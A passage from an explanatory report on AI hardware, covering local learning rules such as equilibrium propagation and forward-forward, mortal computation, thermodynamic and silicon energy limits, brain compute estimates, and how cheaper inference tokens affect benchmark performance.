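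In a simple example, a pointer on a spring has a rest position equal to the weight times the input. With a weight of 0.5 and an input of 2, it rests at 1, but the right answer for that input is 3.

1. The system settles freely, with the pointer at 1.
2. A second spring, a tenth as stiff, pulls the pointer towards 3. The pointer settles at 1.18.
3. The shift of 0.18, divided by the strength of the nudge (0.1) and multiplied by the input (2), gives about 3.6. The exact gradient has a size of 4.

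In symbols, the estimate is

gradient ≈ (1/β) × (∂F/∂θ when nudged − ∂F/∂θ when free)

θ is a weight, F is the total energy including the nudge, and β is the nudge's strength. A weaker nudge is more accurate. With β at 0.01, the estimate is 3.96, but the pointer moves only 0.02, which a noisy device might not register. It is better to nudge the system both towards the answer and away from it. At the original strength, averaging the two estimates gives 4.04.

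In a full network, the nudge spreads from the output through all the connections, and adjusting each weight requires comparing only the states of the parts it connects, with and without the nudge. The hardware must either store one state while it settles into the other or contain two copies of the network. Two copies would have to match closely, because any difference between them would look like an error to correct.

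*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) describes the largest test so far. ImageNet contains 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A ten-layer network trained with equilibrium propagation classified 66.2 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 67.7 percent for the same network trained with backpropagation. The correct category was missing from the network's top five predictions for 13.2 percent of the images with equilibrium propagation and 12.2 percent with backpropagation. The best earlier results with equilibrium propagation were for images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

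This is strong evidence for the learning rule, but Kerjan and colleagues ran everything on GPUs. They chose a type of network that is easy to simulate and say it is unclear whether hardware could run it efficiently. In a smaller network, accuracy hardly changed for nudges between 0.0002 and 0.1, which is encouraging for noisy devices because they could use a fairly strong nudge.

Physical demonstrations of equilibrium propagation and similar methods are tiny by comparison. They include networks of resistors, resistive-memory crossbars and elastic materials. A simplified version of equilibrium propagation, run on a machine made by the quantum-computing company D-Wave, matched software at recognizing handwritten digits. Momeni and colleagues suggest that training through physical dynamics could use up to 10,000 times less energy than training on GPUs. But the D-Wave and crossbar experiments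 stored the two states in external memory, and the saving depends on eliminating that memory.

### Forward-forward

Hinton proposed replacing the forward and backward passes with two forward passes, one on real data and one on false data. To learn handwritten digits, the network sees each image with a label written into its border.

1. The network receives an image of a 7 labelled "7". Every layer adjusts its own weights to raise its "goodness", the sum of its squared outputs.
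2. It receives the image with a wrong label, and every layer adjusts its weights to lower its goodness.
3. Each layer rescales its outputs before passing them on. A layer with outputs of 3 and 4 has a goodness of 25 and passes on 0.6 and 0.8. Without rescaling, the next layer could tell real data from false by the size of the numbers alone and would learn nothing new.
4. To classify a new image, the network tries all ten labels and picks the one with the highest total goodness.

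With forward-forward, unlike backpropagation, no layer has to store its outputs for later or receive an error from the layer above. Hardware with unknown behaviour can sit between the layers without disrupting the learning. But training still requires knowing how each layer's weights affect that layer's outputs, and making small changes to those weights.

Hinton's forward-forward algorithm had an error rate of 1.36 percent on handwritten digits, compared with about 1.4 percent for backpropagation, but it took three times as many passes through the training data. On CIFAR-10, its error rate was 41 percent, compared with 37 to 39 percent for backpropagation. The gap didn't grow when Hinton added a third hidden layer, which suggested that the method might scale.

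Later results are less encouraging. In July 2025, Jaiswal and colleagues knew of no successful use on anything harder than CIFAR-10. Two months later, Gong, Staszewski and Xu reported the first ImageNet results in *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (2025). They trained the same eight-layer design with both methods.

| Test | Categories | Forward-forward | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
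| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90.5% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 23.0% | 46.2% |

The gap widens sharply as the task gets harder. Gong and colleagues raised the ImageNet score to 51.6 percent with a different network, four times wider than the standard design, so extra size can close some of the gap.

Two newer versions reached about 50 percent accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories. *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* (2026), which describes one of them, lists 61.8 percent for backpropagation on the same test. The other, from *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (2026), also scored 73 percent on a 100-category subset of ImageNet with a 16-layer network.

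*The Price of Locality* (Wu, Liu and Chen, 2026) offers two reasons why depth causes problems. All the layers learn at once, so each must adapt to inputs that keep changing as the layers below it learn. Deeper layers also represent different images in increasingly similar ways, which leaves them little to learn from. The mathematical results fit the experiments, but they hold only under restrictive assumptions, and the first gives an upper limit on the error, not its actual size.

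Forward-forward saves memory, but it doesn't save energy on ordinary chips. On small networks, *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025) found that it took 4 to 13 times as long to train as backpropagation and used 3 to 10 times as much energy. Native hardware would have to cut energy use by a larger factor than that to beat backpropagation on ordinary chips. Jaiswal and colleagues estimate savings of 10 to 100 times for a version with random binary signals, with accuracy on CIFAR-10 falling by 10 to 20 percentage points.

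Some groups have used forward-forward and related methods to train physical devices that work with light, sound or microwaves. Momeni and colleagues think it is far from clear that these methods can match backpropagation beyond small laboratory demonstrations. Nearly all the evidence comes from image recognition, so it is unknown how well any of these methods would train a large language model.

### Mortal computation

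Ordinary computers keep software separate from hardware. The same file of weights works on any suitable chip, so a model survives the loss of the machine it runs on. Hinton calls this knowledge immortal, and argues that giving up immortality could bring huge savings in energy and manufacturing cost. A factory could make cheap devices with large, unknown differences between them, and each device would learn weights suited to its own hardware. Those weights would be useless on other devices, so the knowledge would be mortal, dying with the device that learned it.

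The device in the physics-aware example learned a weight of 2, which gave the right output of 4.4 because its true multiplier was 2.2. If that weight were copied to a second device with a multiplier of 1.8, the output would be 3.6. In a deep network, many such errors would combine.

A device is more mortal the more its learning depends on features that nobody has measured. IBM's analog chips also differ from one another, but their weights came from software, so IBM can program another chip from the same file with some loss of accuracy.

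Hinton suggests transferring knowledge between such devices by distillation. The new device learns to reproduce the old one's outputs, including the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. For a photograph of a dog, the probabilities 80 percent dog, 19 percent wolf and 1 percent lorry contain much more information than the label "dog".

Distillation is far slower than copying a file. Retraining Phi-3-mini to tolerate analog noise was a form of distillation, and it took about 22,000 GPU-hours. Copying the model's 7.6 GB of weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take six seconds. The retrained network also started with the original's weights, which a new mortal device would not have. A device that learned efficiently by itself might need much less energy than the GPUs did, but it would still have to work through the training text.

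### What identical copies can share

Identical models can learn from different data at the same time. Suppose three copies of a model each read a different text. The first calculates that a certain weight should rise by 0.02, the second that it should fall by 0.01 and the third that it should rise by 0.05. The training program averages the changes and raises the weight by 0.02 in all three. The copies are still identical, and each has learned from all three texts.

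Developers train large models this way, and it affects how capable the models can become. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. A single device that learned from 17,000 tokens a second would need 28 years to process them, while 10,000 identical copies could do it in about a day. Hinton has since argued that this sharing is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Mortal devices could each train on a different part of the text, but none could add the others' weight changes to its own. They would have to learn from one another's outputs, as people do through language.

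Pooling is also useful after the initial training. In reinforcement learning, many copies of a model attempt tasks, and the developer uses the results to improve all of them. In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Jacob Cannell (2023) points out a disadvantage of the copies, which is that they amount to many instances of a few minds, with much less variety than a human population.

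### Is copying impossible or only expensive?

Cannell, an engineer who writes about the limits of AI hardware, also suggests that future analog minds may be harder to copy than digital ones. In a related exchange, someone replied that a few hundred engineers could solve the problem in a few years if it became important. Both sides largely agreed that the issue was speed and expense.

One proposal in that exchange was to add connections that read the signals between groups of layers, so that another device could learn each group separately. Another was to distil the model once into an ordinary computer and load the result onto all the other devices. A third was to send test signals through the device and work out its weights from the responses.

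The third idea looks surprisingly quick for a crossbar. If one input is 1 and the rest are 0, each neuron's total equals its weight for that input. A layer with 4,096 inputs needs 4,096 tests, and a model with 8 billion weights needs about 2 million. At a microsecond each, the tests would take about two seconds, or a few minutes with each test repeated 100 times to average out noise. The new device would then need its own measurements and corrections to reproduce those weights. In a block of glass with no separate layers to measure, working out the weights would be much harder, and distillation might be the only practical method.

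These replies seem right about copying a finished model but are weaker on pooled learning, where copies exchange changes after every update. An hour-long transfer is acceptable once, but a million of them would take more than a century. Devices that differed only slightly could perhaps still share averaged changes, since networks can learn to tolerate some noise.

Developers could also train one digital model and load it onto every device, as IBM does. This keeps copying and pooled learning, but it gives up some of the savings Hinton expects from cheap, irregular hardware. He gives no figure for those savings, so it is hard to judge how much developers would lose.

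### Chips that can be copied but can't learn

A mortal device could keep learning throughout its life but could not pass on its weights. By contrast, a factory can make thousands of hardwired digital chips like the HC1 with the same weights, and they should all give the same answers because their arithmetic is digital, but none of them can change those weights.

The HC1's small writable adapters recover a little of what it lost. A developer could collect data from thousands of HC1s, use it to train one adapter on GPUs with a digital copy of the same model, and load that adapter onto every chip. Each chip would then benefit from the data collected from the others, but the adapter's small size would limit how much it could learn from that data.

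## Physical limits and the comparison with the brain

Physics would allow computers several million times as energy-efficient as today's chips, but conventional silicon can probably improve only another 150-fold or so. That figure covers only arithmetic, not the memory traffic that uses most of the energy when a GPU generates text for one person. The human brain shows that general intelligence can run on only about 20 watts, though this doesn't mean that efficient hardware has to work like a brain.

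### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information. A bit of unknown value has two possible states. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one and the bit's entropy falls by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't let total entropy fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. Heat Q released at temperature T adds Q/T to their entropy, and therefore

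Q ≥ kT ln 2

k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature (300 kelvin) the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a self-described rough research note, round this to 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule and use it to estimate a limit for 8-bit operations. Each operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and leaves one, so it erases 8 bits, and they allow about two more for intermediate steps. At ten erasures per operation, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. They put current chips at 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

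An ordinary chip couldn't reach Landauer's minimum, because the energy that holds a bit in place has to be much larger. Random heat flips a bit with probability of about e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the energy barrier between 0 and 1. If E is only kT ln 2, the chance is one in two and the bit stores nothing. At 4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules it is one in 16,000, which is far too high for a chip that switches transistors some 10¹⁹ times a second. At 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules it is about one in 10⁴². Conventional transistors turn nearly all of the energy that holds a bit into heat every time they switch.

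### A limit for conventional silicon

Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimate what ordinary digital chips could reach in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. (CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of them.) In their model, an operation uses energy to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them:

E = QN + CLNV²

Q is the energy for switching one transistor, and N is the number of transistors that switch. Each switch also charges a wire of length L, with capacitance C per metre, to voltage V. Nobody knows how small these quantities can become, so the model uses a range for each. The figures are for one 4-bit operation, and the midpoints are geometric means.

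| Quantity | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| Transistors switched, N | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Capacitance per metre, C | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ F |
| Wire length per switch, L | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

The low value of N comes from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch in a typical step. The high value assumes ten times as many transistors, to allow for control circuits and other overhead, with nearly all of them switching.

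Lowering the voltage would save the most energy in the wires, because the energy they use rises with the square of the voltage. Going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut that energy 49-fold. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but Ho and colleagues doubt that complex logic could work reliably at that voltage. The wires' capacitance per metre has hardly changed since 2007.

At the midpoints, transistors and wires each use a little over 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, which gives an efficiency of about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew random values from the ranges many times and got a typical result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. This result is lower because the two energies usually differ, and the larger one then makes up most of the total.

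The size of a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation should use 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That gives a limit of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². Ho and colleagues take this to mean there is an even chance that progress in conventional chips will stop before a further 200-fold gain. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

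The gap between this limit and Landauer's is very large. Even with no wires and the most favourable transistor values, the model gives only 2.8 × 10¹⁷ 8-bit operations per joule, a hundredth of the figure from Davidson and colleagues.

### Measuring the gap from a current chip

The H100 dates from 2022, so the table updates the comparison using Nvidia's newer Rubin GPU. Wccftech lists Rubin's speed in each number format, and AgentWiki, a weaker source, gives its power draw as 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. The table uses the higher power draw and, at 4 bits, Rubin's training speed. Efficiency is in trillions of operations per joule.

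| | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 1.4 | 2.9 | not supported |
| Rubin (2026) | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15 |
| Median silicon limit | 290 | 1,200 | 4,700 |
| Limit divided by Rubin | 170 | 150 | 310 |

The limit and the hardware's efficiency must be compared in the same number format. Dividing the 4-bit limit by Rubin's 16-bit efficiency would wrongly imply that a 2,700-fold improvement remains possible, while dividing the 16-bit limit by Rubin's 4-bit efficiency would wrongly imply only 19-fold.

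Recent progress also looks slower when we compare chips using the same number format. At 16 bits, Rubin is only 1.2 times as efficient as the H100, or 1.6 times at the lower power figure. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) describes a historical trend that would have produced nearly a fourfold gain in the four years between the two chips. It also lists a Meta chip, MTIA, that had already reached 2.1 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. Nvidia has evidently used most of its additional silicon for shorter formats, which can't get much shorter.

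Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* assumes that transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of an atom, and predicts that GPU speeds will level off between 2027 and 2035 at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations a second. Rubin's general-purpose units already perform 1.3 × 10¹⁴. But the forecast leaves out matrix units and stacked chips, so it has little bearing on AI hardware.

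### What the silicon limit leaves out

The most important omission is memory. Ho and colleagues count only wires like those inside an arithmetic unit. At their limit, a 16-bit operation would use 0.0034 picojoules, while an H100 uses 187 picojoules to read a 16-bit weight from memory. In the earlier example of an H200 serving one user, arithmetic used 8.3 of the 1,554 millijoules per token, so bringing it to the silicon limit would save half a percent of the energy. With 200 users, it would save about an eighth. The remaining 150-fold improvement therefore matters mostly for training and reading prompts, and even there it ignores the longer wires across the chip.

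The model also excludes analog and optical computing, and any chip that combines memory with logic, so most native hardware falls outside it. Hardwired digital chips are a partial exception, because they still do arithmetic by switching transistors and charging wires. In the hardwired design by Liu and colleagues, multiplying by a fixed 4-bit weight and adding the result takes more than 200 transistors when each weight has its own multiplier, not far below the 300 that Ho and colleagues assume for a general multiplier. Hardwiring therefore doesn't change the limit on arithmetic much.

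### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased almost nothing could go below it. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so the inputs can't always be recovered from the output alone. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards. One such gate takes two bits, passes on the first unchanged and flips the second if the first is 1. It turns 1, 0 into 1, 1, and applying it again restores 1, 0. A reversible computer could work out an answer, copy it, and then run the calculation backwards to undo its intermediate results instead of erasing them.

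The circuits would also have to recover the energy stored in their wires. Charging a wire abruptly to voltage V wastes ½CV² as heat, where C is now the capacitance of the whole wire. Charging it gradually over a time t wastes only about

(RC/t) × CV²

where R is the resistance. If the charging takes 100 times as long as RC, the loss is a fiftieth of the abrupt one. The chip is then much slower, so it would need more circuits to do the same work in the same time. Ho and colleagues add that designers would have to rework the devices substantially to keep signals in step.

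Davidson and colleagues mention reversible computing as a way past their limit but don't quantify its effect. In 2023 Jacob Cannell described the field as little more than one researcher, Michael Frank, and some graduate students. Reversible computing is a good reason not to call Landauer's figure a final limit, but forecasts about the next few generations of chips should not rely on it.

### How much the brain computes

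Estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and considered several methods of estimation. He thinks 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at less than 10 percent.

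The method he trusts most is to count signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second on average. If modelling the effect of one spike takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The number of operations per spike is the hardest to settle because neuroscientists disagree about how much detail matters. A spike might do little more than add a number to a total, or it might take part in a more complex calculation in the neuron's branches.

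Another method starts with a part of the brain that software can imitate, such as the retina, and scales up. Some recent models of retinal neurons give higher totals, but Carlsmith gives them little weight because the retina may not resemble the rest of the brain.

By Landauer's limit, the brain's twenty watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second at body temperature. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist expected this to be a large overestimate of the brain's actual computation, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon (its output fibre). Some other processes in cells, such as building proteins, are far more efficient.

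These methods estimate how much computation would be sufficient. A different algorithm might need much less, and a computer that can do enough arithmetic could still have too little memory or bandwidth.

If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs 5 × 10¹³ per joule, about seven times as many as Rubin at 8 bits. But estimates range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, which would make the brain anywhere from a fifteenth as efficient as Rubin to more than 600 times as efficient. Measuring the energy per spike at a synapse avoids the uncertain conversion into operations. With 10¹⁴ synapses, the brain uses 0.2 to 2 picojoules each time a spike reaches one. The other figures below follow from earlier examples.

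| System | Energy per weight or synapse used |
|---|---|
| H200, one user | 194 pJ |
| H200, 200 users | 8 pJ |
| HC1, one user | 1.8 pJ |
| IBM's 64-core analog chip, faster mode, arithmetic only | 0.2 pJ |
| Human brain, everything included | 0.2–2 pJ |

By this rough measure, native chips already match the brain, but they lack its capacity. The HC1 holds 8 billion weights, so storing one weight for each of the brain's synapses would take about 12,500 chips, containing about 10 square metres of silicon in total.

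### Cannell's argument that the brain is near a limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, has claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. Cannell disagrees, and gives three reasons for thinking that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the best any conventional, irreversible computer could do.

1. Reliable bits need far more than Landauer's minimum. At room temperature the minimum is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV, a unit suited to single particles), while Cannell puts a reliable bit at about 1 eV.
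2. A synapse multiplies in analog form, and precision requires many charged particles. He estimates about 6,000 eV, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules, for the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second, that comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.
3. Signals have to travel. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must spend the energy of one bit to pass a signal on. For the brain's roughly billion metres of fibres, this adds up to about another watt.

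The brain's actual power is only about ten times this total. If Cannell is right, hardware that matched the brain would have little room to improve unless someone made reversible computing practical.

### The replies

In 2023 a prize contest invited people to check these claims. The winner, writing as DaemonicSigil, disputes all three steps in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. Thermodynamics requires a computer to dissipate only kT ln 2 per erased bit, however reliable the bit is, because a suitable device could recover the rest of the energy. It also doesn't require multiplication to be analog, and the minimum energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication is less than 0.32 eV, about a twenty-thousandth of Cannell's figure. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

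Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which do waste all the energy of each bit. That is a fair reply on the first two points. The median silicon limit of Ho and colleagues works out at about 5,300 eV for a digital 8-bit operation, close to Cannell's 6,000 eV for an analog one. But the reply makes his conclusion a claim about engineering, and he conceded that he should have said so more consistently. Yudkowsky's figure of six orders of magnitude is about right relative to Landauer's limit if the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

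Wires are the weakest part of Cannell's case, as the physicist Steven Byrnes explains in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. When the voltage at one end of a 0.1-millimetre wire rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, it rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire. The bit isn't copied from one tile of wire to the next, so Landauer's argument doesn't apply. Today's wires lose so much energy because chips run them at the same voltage as transistors. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire could carry a readable signal at less than 1 millivolt. Energy rises with the square of voltage, so the wires use as much as a million times more energy than they need.

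Recovering that factor would take switches that work at very low voltage, or billions of tiny converters to raise the voltage at each transistor. Byrnes thinks several such devices are physically sound, and some exist as laboratory prototypes, but he doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

Another winner, spxtr, tested the wire limit against a real product. Over 100 metres, a certain coaxial cable loses 906 milliwatts of a 1-watt signal and could carry 160 billion bits a second. It therefore uses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, roughly 1/200 of the 10 femtojoules that Cannell had given as a lower bound. The cable is too thick to replace the wires on a chip, but it shows that the bound isn't a law of physics. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the organiser, who judged as a layman, had been very sympathetic to Cannell and came away much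 more sceptical.

Even as an engineering claim, Cannell's conclusion depends on how much useful work the brain does. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ multiplications a second on 20 watts, each one uses about 24 times as much energy as the median silicon limit, and if it performs 10¹⁴, each uses more than 200 times as much. Counting every spike at a synapse as a useful 8-bit multiplication also assumes that the brain's algorithm wastes nothing.

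### Byrnes's case for modest hardware

Byrnes argues that AI may need much less hardware than a brain-sized simulation would. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75 percent chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. The estimate excludes training and assumes that researchers have already found the right algorithm and spent about three years improving it.

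Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes but prefers the low end, with 10¹⁴ synapses and one operation per spike. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the RTX 4090 graphics card performs 8.3 × 10¹³. He thinks the true requirement could be about 100 times lower, because a program can carry out the brain's algorithm without imitating neurons. His analogy is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A perfectly faithful emulator ran poorly on a 3-gigahertz PC, but good-enough emulators had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The analogy makes a large reduction plausible, but Byrnes admits he has no justification for the specific factor of 100.

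Memory is the harder requirement. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times what a gaming card holds. Byrnes argues that the brain stores far less information than its number of synapses suggests, because many synapses may hold copies of the same information wherever a calculation needs it. He first estimated 10 gigabytes at most, which the card could read 100 times a second. He raised this limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader pointed to Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. That much would not fit in the card's memory, but Byrnes did not change his probabilities. He suspects that a person uses only a small part of memory at any moment, in which case the rest could sit in slower storage.

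Cannell objected that compressing the brain's information would increase the computation needed to use it, and expected an AI of this kind to need about 1,000 GPUs because of its memory needs. Byrnes replied with a rough comparison. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, uses about 3 × 10¹¹ operations to process and learn from one token. If a tenth of the cortex does similar work for 0.3 seconds per thought, it uses ten times as many operations. So GPT-3's more compact storage doesn't seem to require more arithmetic than the brain's.

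The memory argument is plausible but largely untested. Present methods are some evidence against it, since DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which would fill about 800 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. Byrnes's own main doubt is that researchers might miss some principle the brain uses and make up for it with scale. When he wrote, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected human-level AI to need about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, over 3,000 times his upper bound.

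### Efficient hardware need not resemble a brain

The brain is good evidence that intelligence can run on far less power than a rack of GPUs uses, but we can't tell from it how much of the saving would come from better circuits and how much from a better algorithm. If Byrnes is right, most of the saving would come from the algorithm, and existing chips would be enough.

Cannell also concludes that efficient AI will have to be brain-like, with slow, dense circuits that store and compute in the same place. Keeping memory beside arithmetic does save energy, as the HC1 and IBM's NorthPole show. But both chips are digital and don't use spikes, and the HC1 runs through its entire network 17,000 times a second, while neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second.

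Brains and chips also work under different constraints. A brain has to grow from a single cell, live on food and send signals along fibres at no more than about 100 metres a second. Byrnes suspects that the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, exists largely to compensate for slow signals. A chip doesn't have that problem, and it can also save energy by serving many users at once, which a brain can't do. In the H200 example, sharing each read of the weights among 200 users cut the energy per token 23-fold.

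Some tasks need far fewer resources than a brain has. A network with fewer than 50 million weights can play chess far better than any human, while even a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Byrnes cites this comparison from the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

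## How cheaper and faster inference affects capability

Native hardware computes the same function as the GPU it replaces, so at best it gives the same answers, and the HC1's answers are somewhat worse. Any gain in capability must come from how people use the savings. They could let a model reason for longer or try a task several times, run more agents at once, run a larger model, get answers sooner, or do AI research more cheaply.

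### From saved energy to extra tokens

Suppose energy makes up a share s of the cost of a token, and new hardware uses k times less energy but otherwise costs the same. The cost of a token is then multiplied by

1 − s + s/k

If energy is 10 percent of the cost of producing tokens, a tenfold energy saving makes them 9 percent cheaper, so the same budget buys 1.1 times as many.

Electricity's actual share of the cost is probably lower. Epoch AI estimates that a large US data centre with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year in total. Based on Epoch's figures for electricity price, utilisation and overheads, electricity accounts for about $0.59 billion of that, or 7 percent. Cutting energy use tenfold would then make tokens 6 percent cheaper. The lifespan of the equipment affects the cost far more. Epoch estimates that having to replace it after three years would raise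 the total to about $13 billion a year, and the extra $4.5 billion is over eight times the saving on electricity. This is a risk for owners of hardwired chips, which become obsolete along with their models.

If power is the limit instead, the same saving can allow up to ten times as many tokens, but when each chip is no faster or cheaper than before, the operator has to buy ten times as many chips. A tenfold increase also requires the same saving across all the data centre's power use, not just the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, GPUs account for about 40 percent of the power in an AI data centre. If their energy per token fell tenfold and nothing else changed, power per token would fall to 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of its old value, and output would rise only 1.6-fold. The actual increase would be somewhat larger because the chips would also need less cooling.

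Power is scarce, at least in the United States. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, cites an insurance broker's estimate that data-centre power has grown by an average of 19 percent a year since 2000, and grid capacity by 2 percent. A specialist at the insurance firm Marsh told Arshad she expects 50 to 60 percent of data-centre projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedules developers are counting on. In November 2026, voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

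Still, limited access to electricity looks more like a cause of delay than a fixed ceiling. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity but struggles to get it to data centres. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reasons that companies willing to pay for the chips will probably manage to pay for the power, because it costs much less. xAI, for example, used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that shortages of skilled labour and equipment also hold projects back. Efficient chips are therefore worth most to an operator who already has the money and would otherwise wait years for a grid connection.

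### What extra tokens buy

The best measurements come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It gave frontier models far larger token budgets than usual. A model could submit many answers to a task, and in half the runs it was told whether each one was right. The table shows the average gain between the usual budget and the largest one tested.

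| Test | Tokens per attempt | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 |

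On FrontierMath, using ten times as many tokens raised scores by about 12 percentage points. This figure is uncertain because the gain varied widely between models and the test used only 12 problems, so a 12-point gain means fewer than two more problems solved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a similar gain took 78 times as many tokens. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual token budget.

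The two software tests gained little because their usual token budgets were already large. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on such tasks by about 25 percent, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. AISI also estimated the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did.

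In an earlier cybersecurity study, AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used. Each doubling adds about the same number of points, so each equal gain takes about twice as many additional tokens as the one before. If FrontierMath scores also follow this pattern, a tenfold energy saving is worth very different amounts to different operators.

| What limits the operator | Extra tokens | Gain on FrontierMath |
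|---|---|---|
| Money, with energy at 7 percent of the cost | 1.07× | 0.3 points |
| Power, with savings only in the chips | 1.6× | 2.3 points |
| Power, with savings in the whole facility | 10× | 11.7 points |

Extra tokens stop helping when a model stops producing new ideas. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, 92 to 100 percent of the runs without feedback ended with tokens left over because the model kept giving much the same answer. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) reports the same pattern in agents that were training other models. On an easy set of school mathematics problems, about 90 percent of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget. On a much harder competition, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more solved problem, which could have been luck. The agents spent the tokens refining their first strategy when they needed a different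 one.

It can also be hard to tell which answer is best. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether agents can organise scattered information. Combining three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra by majority vote tripled the number of tokens used but raised the score by only half a point, a difference well within chance. Picking the best run would have added 4.5 points, but that required the answer key, which isn't available in real work.

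Current hardwired chips would also struggle with budgets this large. The AISI runs summarised earlier work only after the context passed 130,000 tokens, and a KV cache for that much text would take up about eleven HC1 chips. The budgets include both input and output tokens, so hardware that makes only decoding cheaper would reduce only part of the cost.

### More agents and larger models

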